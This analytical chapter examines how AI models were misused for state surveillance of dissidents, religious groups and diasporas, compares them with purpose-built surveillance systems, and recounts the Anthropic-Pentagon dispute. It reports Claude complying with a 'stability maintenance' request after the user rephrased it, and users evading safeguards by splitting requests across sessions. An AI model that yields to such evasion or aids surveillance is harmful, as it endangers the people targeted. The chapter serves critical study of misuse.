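Anthropic's investigators find suspicious accounts through the company's detection systems and sometimes through tips from other companies. They look for other accounts that share infrastructure with these, such as an exit point of a VPN, a service that hides where a user is. Then they try to work out who the users are from their language, their choice of targets and the templates they upload. Some users say who they are, as in one Chinese case where a user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state. Anthropic bans the accounts and, where the activity reached beyond its platform, passes details to other companies and to authorities.

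This method shows investigators the conversations in detail but little else. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users who had ChatGPT debug code for a social media monitoring tool. OpenAI could read the code but could not see whether anybody ran it.

To measure uplift, Anthropic would need a baseline, such as the number of files an office produced each month before it had Claude. The surveillance chapter has no measured baseline for any case. Anthropic's statement that one operator did the work of a team is the judgment of people who have seen the conversations. It has some value as evidence, but nobody can quantify it.

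Anthropic also says that its cases are not typical misuse and that it chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, so they can't show how common this use is. Every case also ended in a ban, which matters more for the argument about complicity. If a supplier knew what a security bureau was doing and kept the account open, perhaps under a government contract, the case would not appear in a report like this. The reports are therefore much better evidence of models' ability to do this work than of how often suppliers knowingly let it continue.

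A company that publishes such a report wants to look vigilant, and a story about how much one person achieved with Claude is also an advertisement for Claude. Outsiders can't read the conversations, although they can sometimes check the account names and web addresses that the companies publish.

### Claude as an analyst

According to the chapter's opening summary, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios repeated these figures in its news story.

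Anthropic's detailed account of the case supports them only in part. It describes one operator who ran four streams of work at once. The operator supplied material in several languages, and Claude translated it, summarized it and filled in Chinese-language templates for research files, leads and daily digests. The templates covered each target's scandals, China-related activities and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles," a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. The targets included senior Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and an instructor at a college linked to Falun Gong. The operator collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media handles and floor plans of religious buildings.

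The detailed account doesn't mention the many teams or the thousands of investigations, and Anthropic doesn't say where those figures come from. Two thousand investigations a month is about 90 per working day, which would give a single operator roughly five minutes for each. At that speed, either the process was almost fully automatic or most of the "investigations" were short summaries that nobody checked. The unit may also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to AI. It is safer to conclude that one person with Claude could produce multilingual files every day that would otherwise have needed several analysts and translators.

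A second Chinese case involved three operations in what the Party calls "stability maintenance," meaning the suppression of unrest and dissent. In one, a police academy student had Claude produce guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control." The recommended measures included stopping people before they could file petitions, summoning them for coercive talks, and closely watching their movements and communications. Claude assigned people to these categories in response to a single prompt.

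This is the clearest example in the chapter of a model helping to decide what should happen to named individuals. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude picked out the 10 people or the student's material had already marked them, so the model's part in selecting them is unclear. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any police force acted on the guidance, which the student might conceivably have written as an exercise.

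The other two operations look more like daily office work. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to collect material through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send reports to supervisors every day. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. The bureau also asked Claude for details of upcoming events overseas, including the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic regards this scouting of protests as the most serious part of the case.

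The bureau then wrote up its method in a manual for colleagues, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The bureau was already using the tool every day, which is better evidence that the tool was useful than the manual or a high test score.

In another Chinese operation, a user ran 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles through Claude each day. Anthropic believes with medium confidence that the user was a government contractor. Claude scored the articles for political sensitivity, put quotation marks around phrases such as "human rights violations" and wrote briefings for officials, some of which recommended enforcement by particular ministries. Anthropic says the case involved no new capability. A few people could read 30 articles a day, so the user mainly saved on wages.

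The Iranian case involved much more material. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two connected units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets, and the analysis listed 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Reading all the tweets at ten seconds each would take a person about 430 hours.

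Even so, it is hard to say how much the model contributed to the result. The unit carried out a social-network analysis, which maps who replies to whom and who repeats whose posts. This is mostly counting, which ordinary software can do. The unit also asked Claude to assess the posts for opposition sentiment, which is closer to what a language model adds to ordinary software. Anthropic doesn't say how each part contributed to the list of 39, or how many of those accounts the unit already knew about. The same organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, but Anthropic doesn't credit that total to Claude.

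The remaining analytic case involves an account that Anthropic banned in June 2026 and linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each answer. The platform then produced briefings in formal Arabic, probably for government customers in the Persian Gulf.

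Reporting by the journalism network Forbidden Stories gives this case some outside support. In 2023, it described an S2T product from a brochure it had found in leaked Colombian military files, and the features in the brochure closely match what Anthropic observed. The platform was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no sign that the later steps in the brochure, such as infiltrating private chat groups and hacking phones, had been used on real people before the ban.

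Most of these users were in or linked to China and Iran. That may partly reflect where Anthropic looks, or how easily such users stand out, since it doesn't offer Claude in either country and any official who uses it there is already breaking the rules. In its chapter on propaganda, Anthropic also describes an operation that it links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on journalists, and on United Nations experts who had criticized the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

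### Claude as an engineer

The Mali case is the largest in this chapter by number of people within reach. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The subscriber designed it to cover all three of the country's mobile networks, which together have about 25 million SIM cards.

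The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also recognizes people by voice when they change SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, guesses when a secret meeting has taken place, and matches people against the national biometric register. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, the design dropped the warrant check from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and let the service keep the results indefinitely.

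Anthropic is inconsistent about whether Claude also wrote dossiers. It says in its opening summary that Claude designed the software and did not analyze the dossiers, but in its detailed account it says that the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers on any tasked phone number." It later adds that the platform ran entirely on the service's own premises, using local AI models. Most likely, Claude wrote the program and a different model writes the dossiers, but Anthropic doesn't say so directly. If the consultant used Claude to test the program on real phone numbers, the two statements about Claude's role could both be true.

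The 25 million figure describes the platform's reach, not the number of people officers have looked up, and one person may have several SIM cards. Still, even a much smaller working system would be remarkable for one consultant to build, and the case is the best evidence in the chapter that a general model can replace scarce engineers. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many engineers or months the project would otherwise have taken.

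The two Iranian units also used Claude for programming. One built a web interface for a case-management system called Arman, working from the system's code. A person's file in Arman held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action." The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to help build a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users in bulk. It also made tools for linking messaging accounts and phone numbers to real names. The units shared no programmers or code, but both used Claude to solve the same problems with the same central system.

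An Iranian user had Claude design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined license-plate recognition with interception of phone identifiers, presumably so that the authorities could link a car to the phones inside it.

Closing a bureau's account stops it from using Claude to write its files, at least until it finds another model, but the bureau keeps any software it has already written with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the Malian consultant ended the design work but had no effect on the platform already in place. A supplier of a hosted model has little control over such software once the conversation ends, so it has to notice the project while the customer is still building.

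### The operation against Uyghurs in Syria

One Chinese operation used Claude at nearly every stage, from preparing the data to talking to the people concerned. Its main targets were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of China, who had joined Syria's new army. China designates their units as terrorist groups. The user wanted informants with access to these units and offered to pay for reports about the units.

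The user collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels using software separate from Claude. Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and mapped who knew whom. It also helped profile people who might be open to recruitment because of money troubles, disillusionment or separation from their families. The user noted which targets still had relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives to put pressure on the targets.

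The recruitment itself followed and lasted several days. The user didn't speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It also laid out the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer.

This is uplift in depth more than in speed or scale. One user sustained a conversation that would normally have required a fluent speaker with local knowledge. The comparison with working unaided is fairly simple because the user apparently couldn't have done it alone. A translation program would have helped, but it wouldn't have suggested what to write next or judged whether the military vocabulary sounded right.

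The case is harder to classify as repression because many states would try to recruit informants inside foreign armed units that they regard as terrorists, and because Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. But the user also targeted unarmed Uyghurs, searching for Uyghur businesses in Syria and planning a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad that included mass complaints to get their accounts removed.

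### Surveillance cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's reports contain few cases in which users monitored people with ChatGPT itself. More often, users asked it to help design, describe or sell a monitoring system.

Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a social media tool from early 2025 that would find online calls to attend human rights protests. In this promotional material, they claimed that the tool's findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this. The users also had ChatGPT debug the tool's code, which named a small version of Meta's open-weight model, Llama, for the analysis. Neither American company had adapted anything for the tool.

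OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. The user did not ask for help building the system. Other users tried to profile particular critics. One asked who was funding an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned public information that didn't answer either question. OpenAI called its cases a "limited snapshot" and thought they showed individuals using ChatGPT, not whole institutions adopting it.

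OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest account of intimidation. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described more than 100 tactics. Operators had filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, spread a fake obituary of one activist, and posed as US immigration officials to warn another that their public statements were illegal. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators.

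OpenAI checked some of this against public material. It found posts announcing the activist's death at about the right time, and many fake copies of another critic's account. It could neither prove nor disprove other claims. Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who said she was unfamiliar with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation.

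The case is weak evidence about what ChatGPT contributes to repression, because the user mostly used it to polish prose. It is more informative about general models as a whole, since the user's reports describe teams systematically using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly by running open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. If the reports are right, the accounts that suppliers of hosted models can find and ban may make up only a small part of police use.

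### Who adapted the models

None of these reports mentions a supplier changing its model for the customer. The users adapted the models to their tasks with written instructions, saved routines and software.

| Operation | Who adapted the model or built around it | How they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-affairs desk | The operator | Report templates, and instructions to write from "China's standpoint" |
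| "Stability maintenance" | Police and state security users | Role instructions, saved routines for Claude Code, an office manual |
| News monitoring for officials | Probably a contractor | Rules on terminology and an automated daily process |
| Iranian units | Members of the units | New software connected to the Arman system |
| S2T platform | The surveillance vendor | Sorting instructions, with a commercial platform around them |
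| Lakana 360 | The consultant | New software that runs with local models |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Probably a contractor | Separate collection software, and role instructions for Claude |
| Protest monitoring, 2025 | The users who pitched the tool | Code that ChatGPT debugged and that apparently ran on Llama |

Under the tailoring test, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are not complicit in any row. The test does apply to other suppliers in a few rows. S2T was building a surveillance product for sale, and the Malian consultant built one to order, so both would be complicit if their customers used the products for persecution. But when an office writes its own templates, as the religious-affairs desk did, there is no vendor between it and the model's developer to hold complicit.

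These cases still aren't counterexamples to the test, because the users took steps to hide what they were doing from the suppliers. Anthropic says that all of them tried to evade its detection systems. Many also broke its rules on where people may use Claude. None was much like a bureau with an open contract and an account manager. The reports strongly support the factual claim that unadapted models can do this work. The suppliers say they banned the users once they understood what was going on.

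It is harder to say how quickly the suppliers should have found out. The state security bureau produced briefings daily, and in one of the "stability maintenance" operations Claude complied across many sessions without being stopped by any safeguard. Anthropic doesn't say how long each account was active before the ban. Failing to notice an account for three days is very different from failing to notice it for six months, so this is probably the most useful figure missing from the chapter.

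### What the models refused

Claude refused many of the most explicit requests. In the Syrian operation, it declined several, including requests for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. It also refused the Iranian units when they openly asked for profiling or propaganda. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was making tools to infect the devices of people inside Iran.

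Refusals were less reliable when the work looked technical. Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software. The safeguards were also less consistent when the user making infection tools split the work into smaller pieces across several sessions. This fits Hall's finding that models almost always agreed to make small changes to repressive software.

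Some of the Iranian tools, such as a fake page for collecting national ID numbers, had an obvious purpose, though the purpose of a technical request isn't always clear. Claude worked from Arman's own code, so its input probably included the fields for a person's beliefs and criminal record.

Claude at first refused to process the police academy student's weekly "stability maintenance" report, but it complied after the student rephrased the request and produced the guidance naming 10 people.

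OpenAI's models sometimes gave partial help. The company's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is mostly about propaganda, but it also describes a user who asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons," analyze them and send out alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data but left out how to collect it. It also refused another group of users' request for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li.

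Even a firm refusal may have little effect on an operation. The user who had ChatGPT edit police status reports had first asked it for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign attracted almost no attention online, so the refusal might have lowered its quality, but nobody can tell whether it did.

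Refusals could also help a supplier find accounts it should investigate. If a user is refused a report on people to be "controlled" and immediately rewords the request, that is a fairly clear warning sign. Anthropic says it is using these failures to develop new safeguards and train its models, but it does not say whether refusals led it to any of the accounts.

### Evidence of harm to the people targeted

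None of the reports traces an arrest to something a model wrote. In Mali, the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that the security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic cites this as background but doesn't connect any of those people with Lakana 360. In Syria, people answered messages that Claude helped write, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them agreed to inform, or what happened to the fighters they might have informed on.

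OpenAI has somewhat better evidence of harm, though from a case in which the operators used its model for little of the harmful work. X had restricted the account of Hui Bo, one of the critics the police user described, and fakes filled the search results for his name. The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and that police had arrested and interrogated a young woman in China over a tweet. Operators have reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors, and three of the accounts they had attacked, including Hui's, were still active at the end of November 2025.

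The lack of a documented arrest is not good evidence that none took place. A supplier sees the file its model writes but not what the police do with it, and detainees rarely learn how the police chose them. Harm can also occur before any arrest, since a bureau that knows where a march will start can photograph everyone who comes.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published evidence tying Claude or ChatGPT to harm suffered by anyone in a file the model helped to write. That gap matters under a rule that holds a supplier responsible only if its help had a substantial effect on the wrong. In the Cisco case, the Ninth Circuit could rely on allegations that tied the company's system to particular victims.

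## Comparisons with purpose-built surveillance systems

Step 3 of the objection is that general-purpose models sometimes add more to repression than purpose-built tools do. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have published can't establish this, because they describe what people did with a general-purpose model but not what the same people could have done with a purpose-built tool.

### What a fair comparison needs

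A fair comparison would give similar analysts the same task and the same data, with some using a purpose-built surveillance system and others a general-purpose model. If an intelligence officer tests the specialist product and a student tests the general model, the officer may do better because of experience. If one tool can search the national phone register and the other has only public posts, the result will mostly reflect the difference in data. The comparison could measure how many people are correctly identified in a day, but to support a claim about repression it should ideally also measure what happened to those people.

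A study comparing analysts who use a purpose-built surveillance system with analysts who use a hosted general-purpose model should include three more groups. A group working unaided would show how much each tool helps. A group using the best open-weight model would show how much the hosted model adds to what a bureau could have anyway. The last group should have both kinds of tool, because a real bureau can buy both.

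No public study seems to meet this standard. Hussain tested what ChatGPT would explain, but did not compare it with a specialist product or carry out any surveillance. Lermen and colleagues compared language models with an older matching technique, but not with a police product. Vendors have little reason to lend their systems to critics, and an experiment on real dissidents would be indefensible. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) also reports that companies disclose so little that it is often hard to tell whether AI played any part in a case.

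Vendors' advertising is a poor substitute for test results. The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* describes a police technology conference in China where it was hard to tell how many of the systems worked and how many were hype aimed at winning contracts.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of what purpose-built surveillance achieves date from before police could use today's language models. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied the face-recognition technology that Chinese security agencies bought between 2013 and 2019. They searched nearly three million government contracts for the names of 7,837 face-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. One 2018 contract required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using news reports of 9,267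 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

Local agencies bought more face recognition in the quarter after an episode of unrest. A simple comparison of places is therefore misleading, because agencies tend to buy the technology where unrest has already occurred, which could make the technology look like the cause.

The economists got around this problem by using the weather. Storms can keep protesters at home, and extreme weather can also cause hardship that sets off protests. From 18 weather variables, and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) would have in each quarter. They then checked whether weather that favored unrest produced less of it where the police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, their model is:

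unrest = (a × weather) + (b × technology) + (c × weather × technology) + other factors

"Weather" is the unrest predicted from the weather, and "technology" is the number of face-recognition security contracts the prefecture had signed by the previous quarter. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. If c is negative, the technology weakens the link between weather and unrest.

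In the simplest version, a was 0.92 and c was −0.23, with everything measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a quantity varies. The effect of weather was therefore 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology. One standard deviation more technology reduced it by a quarter, to 0.69. The margin of error for that reduction runs from almost zero to about a half.

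Adding high-resolution cameras to face recognition made a large difference. When police had bought both, the same increase in the combined stock cut the effect of weather by half, and the published coefficients imply a somewhat larger cut. Cameras without the software had no detectable effect. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the reduction arose simply because places keen on new technology were calmer.

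Beraja and colleagues make a good but inconclusive case that face recognition helped the police suppress unrest. The weather was random, but police forces didn't buy the software at random, so those that bought it may have changed their tactics in other ways at the same time. The study also counts episodes of unrest, not arrests or people too frightened to speak. Since it compares more face recognition with less, it covers only the purpose-built half of the comparison that step 3 requires.

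*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar pattern using different data. The researchers used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from China and linked them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves reduced protests only within about 200 meters and may have pushed some a few streets away. The researchers think face recognition lets police find organizers before a protest grows, but they report only a correlation.

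Foreign governments evidently value such systems too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Trade figures show that governments want these systems, but do not show how well the systems work.

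### What specialist vendors sell

Vendors of purpose-built surveillance systems often sell a continuing service. *Surveillance as a Service* (Au, 2021) uses its title phrase for complex systems that come with a simple interface, regular updates and technical support, so that customers need little technical knowledge. One of its examples is IDEMIA, a French face-recognition company whose government customers have included Bangladesh, Kenya and Mali as well as Norway and the United States. An ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model does not include staff to connect it to a police force's cameras or repair the connection when it fails.

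Some specialist products also do things that a chatbot can't. In 2021, the Chinese company Dahua launched a camera system that alerts the operator when someone unfurls a banner. An analyst quoted in Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* could see no reason to detect banners automatically except to track protests. It is hard to think of a clearer case of tailoring, but it isn't publicly known which police forces, if any, use the feature.

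Other specialist products don't work. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia's security service, the FSB, hired a company in Kazan called Mikord to build Pauk ("spider"), an AI system meant to read the news, pick out activists and opposition figures, and forecast protests. Mikord failed to produce a stable system that could combine news collected on an outside network with the FSB's own files on a closed one.

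Mikord had adapted its product to political policing as closely as it could, but apparently contributed nothing useful. An ordinary chatbot would probably have given an FSB officer more help with reading the news. Because step 3 is qualified by "sometimes," one failed product is enough to make it true in that weak sense. But outperforming a product that doesn't work is a low standard, and a general model would not have solved Mikord's problem of connecting the two networks.

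### The stages of surveillance

Which kind of tool adds more depends on the part of the job. The table divides surveillance into five stages.

| Stage | Specialist equipment and state powers | What a general model can add | What the model still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Cameras, phone intercepts, border and bank records | Software that gathers and stores the data | Equipment and access to networks |
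| Identifying people | Face and voice recognition, license-plate readers, phone registers | Guesses about who wrote a post, from its details | Names or records to match |
| Analyzing | Word filters, maps of contacts, searchable databases | Reading, translating and summarizing | Material to read |
| Deciding | Watch lists, risk scores | Rankings and recommended measures | An official willing to act on them |
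| Enforcing | Police, courts, prisons | Paperwork and messages to targets | People to carry out the orders |

A general-purpose model's advantage is greatest in analysis, where governments used to need many human readers. The Insider describes how Chinese internet users evaded censorship by writing "river crab," which in Chinese sounds like "harmonization," the official euphemism for censorship. Word filters missed the pun, so internet companies employed thousands of people to catch such tricks. Newer AI systems can do much of that reading. Chinese censors use systems trained for the job, but an unmodified general-purpose model can also recognize puns.

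Programming is another kind of scarce labor, as the Malian case showed. The model's only contribution to the collection stage was writing the software, and the platform would have had nothing to process without access to the country's phone networks.

An exposed police system in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, shows how much a government can know without using a language model. The German broadcaster DW describes it as a demonstration version filled with real data. It had nearly 12,000 entries, according to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), and combined passport details, phone numbers, relationships, financial data and camera footage. Some entries concerned foreign journalists who had never been to the city. A general model could search and summarize such files quickly, but it could not have produced the passport records or camera footage.

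A state usually can't put cameras outside an exile's home or order a foreign phone company to hand over records, so public posts may be most of what a bureau has on people abroad. Its analysts may also need to read several languages. A general model probably adds more over specialist equipment here than in domestic surveillance, though nobody has measured the difference. This is consistent with the large share of Anthropic's cases that involved diasporas.

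### Using both kinds of tool together

Two tools are complements if having one makes the other more useful. Face recognition and cameras were complements in the Chinese data, and language models and cameras seem to be becoming complements too.

Chinese police forces are now adding language models to camera networks installed about a decade ago. Olcott (2026) reports in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* that the latest products from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, let officers search footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat." The previous system could search automatically only if the officer had a matching image. Some forces are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the servers that process the footage.

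The upgrades are cheap because the expensive equipment is already installed, including the cameras without which the language model would have no footage to search. In the 12 tenders that Olcott examined, budgets ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million yuan per district. Analysts put the nationwide cost of the first generation of hardware and installation at 300 billion yuan.

An invented example shows what this does to the question of which tool adds more. Suppose a bureau can identify and write files on the following numbers of critics each month:

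| Tools | Files per month |
|---|---|
| Neither tool | 10 |
| Cameras with face recognition | 50 |
| General model | 30 |
| Both | 400 |

The general model adds 20 files a month if the bureau has no cameras and 350 if it has them. The cameras add 40 files a month without the model and 370 with it. Testing each tool alone would make both look fairly weak and would miss most of their combined effect.

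*AI-tocracy* reports that police forces that bought face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, but a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs, presumably because someone had to study the software's output. General-purpose language models can now do some of that desk work, so a force that already has face recognition may gain more from them than a force without it, although no one has yet tested this.

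The vendor S2T, which was building its surveillance platform on Claude, is the clearest known case of a company combining the two kinds of tool. The user Anthropic banned had also used Claude to write posts for profiles that were probably fake, and had a stock of more than 255 invented accounts. Because S2T's product had a general model inside it, a buyer choosing between that product and Claude would not really have been choosing between a purpose-built tool and a general one.

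S2T was advertising a similar product by early 2023, so it did not need Claude to enter the market. Claude may have made the classification cheaper or more accurate, but nobody outside the company can compare the new version with the old one.

Specialist vendors can also use a general model to find customers. The operator who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria had Claude draft bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to Chinese government offices.

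Work for the police can also benefit a firm's general products. Beraja and colleagues found that face-recognition firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after their first security contract in a place with recent unrest. The increase included software for commercial customers. A product that looks general-purpose to a later buyer may therefore derive partly from earlier police work, which makes it harder to separate suppliers that tailor their products from those that don't.

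### Cheaper surveillance of the same targets

Axios paraphrases Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but is not fundamentally changing whom governments target. He describes the users as automating parts of existing intelligence jobs.

The published cases mostly fit this. Anthropic says the operators in nearly all of its surveillance cases went after dissident and diaspora communities that their governments had long targeted. In a separate case, an Iran-linked user who profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora started from an existing list.

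This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's investigators use an account's targets to work out who is behind it. Monitoring Tibetan and Falun Gong groups, for example, is a reason to link an account to the Chinese state. An official who used Claude to watch a new target group would be harder to recognize as an official.

Lower costs can also change who gets targeted within a community. Suppose a bureau has $60,000 a month to spend on files about a banned movement. At $300 a file, it can afford 200 and will probably choose the leaders. If a model cuts the cost to $15, the bureau can afford 4,000. It is still targeting the same movement, but it now has files on 3,800 more people who were once too unimportant to watch, including ordinary members who come to one meeting a year.

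Surveillance may also become easier for groups other than governments. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators collected material from over 500 social media channels, sorted people inside Iran by traits such as age, politics and arrest history, and compiled psychological files on dozens of them. Klein's remark was about governments, so this case doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that lower costs affect who carries out surveillance.

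If Klein is right about governments, general models are unlikely to have created many new campaigns of repression, but they could have made existing ones much larger. Growth in existing campaigns would be enough for Step 3, provided there is evidence that a specialist tool would have produced less of it. The public cases don't include that comparison.

### Substitutes and decisive contributions

A bureau that loses access to one general-purpose model can often use another, and Klein has seen some of Claude's users move to open-source models. Claude presumably had some advantage for them, perhaps better results or convenience, but how much they lost by moving is unknown.

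Good substitutes are easy to get. HRF names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both Chinese, among the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware, but a national security service can afford it, and private companies already rent out access to the model. Chinese police have many domestic options, including the DeepSeek and Qwen models mentioned in the reports that a police user gave ChatGPT to edit. Huawei and Hikvision now both sell cameras with built-in language models, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

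Even the chips used to train a model can be Chinese. According to The Insider, DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei processors. The Insider also reports that China can't yet make enough advanced chips and still relies partly on smuggled ones, so the supply of substitutes is limited.

A Chinese police force can therefore summarize Chinese posts without any American company, so an American model is unlikely to be decisive for that work. Yet some Chinese security offices went to the trouble of using Claude in secret. This suggests that Claude had some advantage over domestic models for at least part of their work, but it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

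Claude's contribution is more likely to have been decisive in Mali. With a weaker model, the consultant might have been unable to build the national platform, or might have needed to hire engineers who were hard to find in Bamako. If so, Claude was decisive in building the platform. It wasn't needed to run the platform, which uses local models and kept working after the ban.

Claude would not have been the only decisive contributor, because the platform also depended on access to the phone networks. The same is true in the invented example of the bureau with cameras. The bureau would lose 350 of its 400 files without the general model and 370 without the cameras, so unless it could replace the model or the cameras, both suppliers would be decisive for most of the same files. A model company therefore can't show that its contribution wasn't decisive by pointing out that the bureau also needed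 cameras, intercepts or a state database. It would have to show that the bureau had another model that could do the same work.

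## What suppliers have done and been asked to do

AI companies don't use the tailoring test to decide whom to serve. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts of the security offices in their threat reports because of what the users were doing, although neither company had built anything special for them. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveilling and profiling people without their consent and violating their civil liberties or human rights, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). This policy is stricter than the copyright rule in *Cox*, under which a supplier may keep serving customers it knows are breaking the law.

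But the companies gave up very little by closing these accounts. The users had hidden who they were, and most worked for governments that Anthropic doesn't sell to. It is harder for a supplier to enforce its standards against a large customer with an open contract, and in 2026 Anthropic fell out with one of the largest, the US Department of Defense.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defense work were looser than its commercial terms and allowed the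 analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That fall, the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

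On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

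Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, not tech executives. This argument is serious because a president answers to voters, Congress and the courts, while Amodei answers to none of them for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more narrowly that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of AI the military depends on. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, described one way this could happen, saying its leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

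An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. In an authoritarian state, much repressive surveillance is legal. If Anthropic had accepted any lawful use from every government, its rules on where people may use Claude would have been almost its only reason to object to much of what the Chinese police were doing. The standard is more defensible in a country with independent courts, but even there it depends on what legislators have thought to prohibit.

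### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had acted illegally. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no sound basis for thinking that Anthropic would do this, and concluded that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. She agreed that the Department was free to buy AI from another company.

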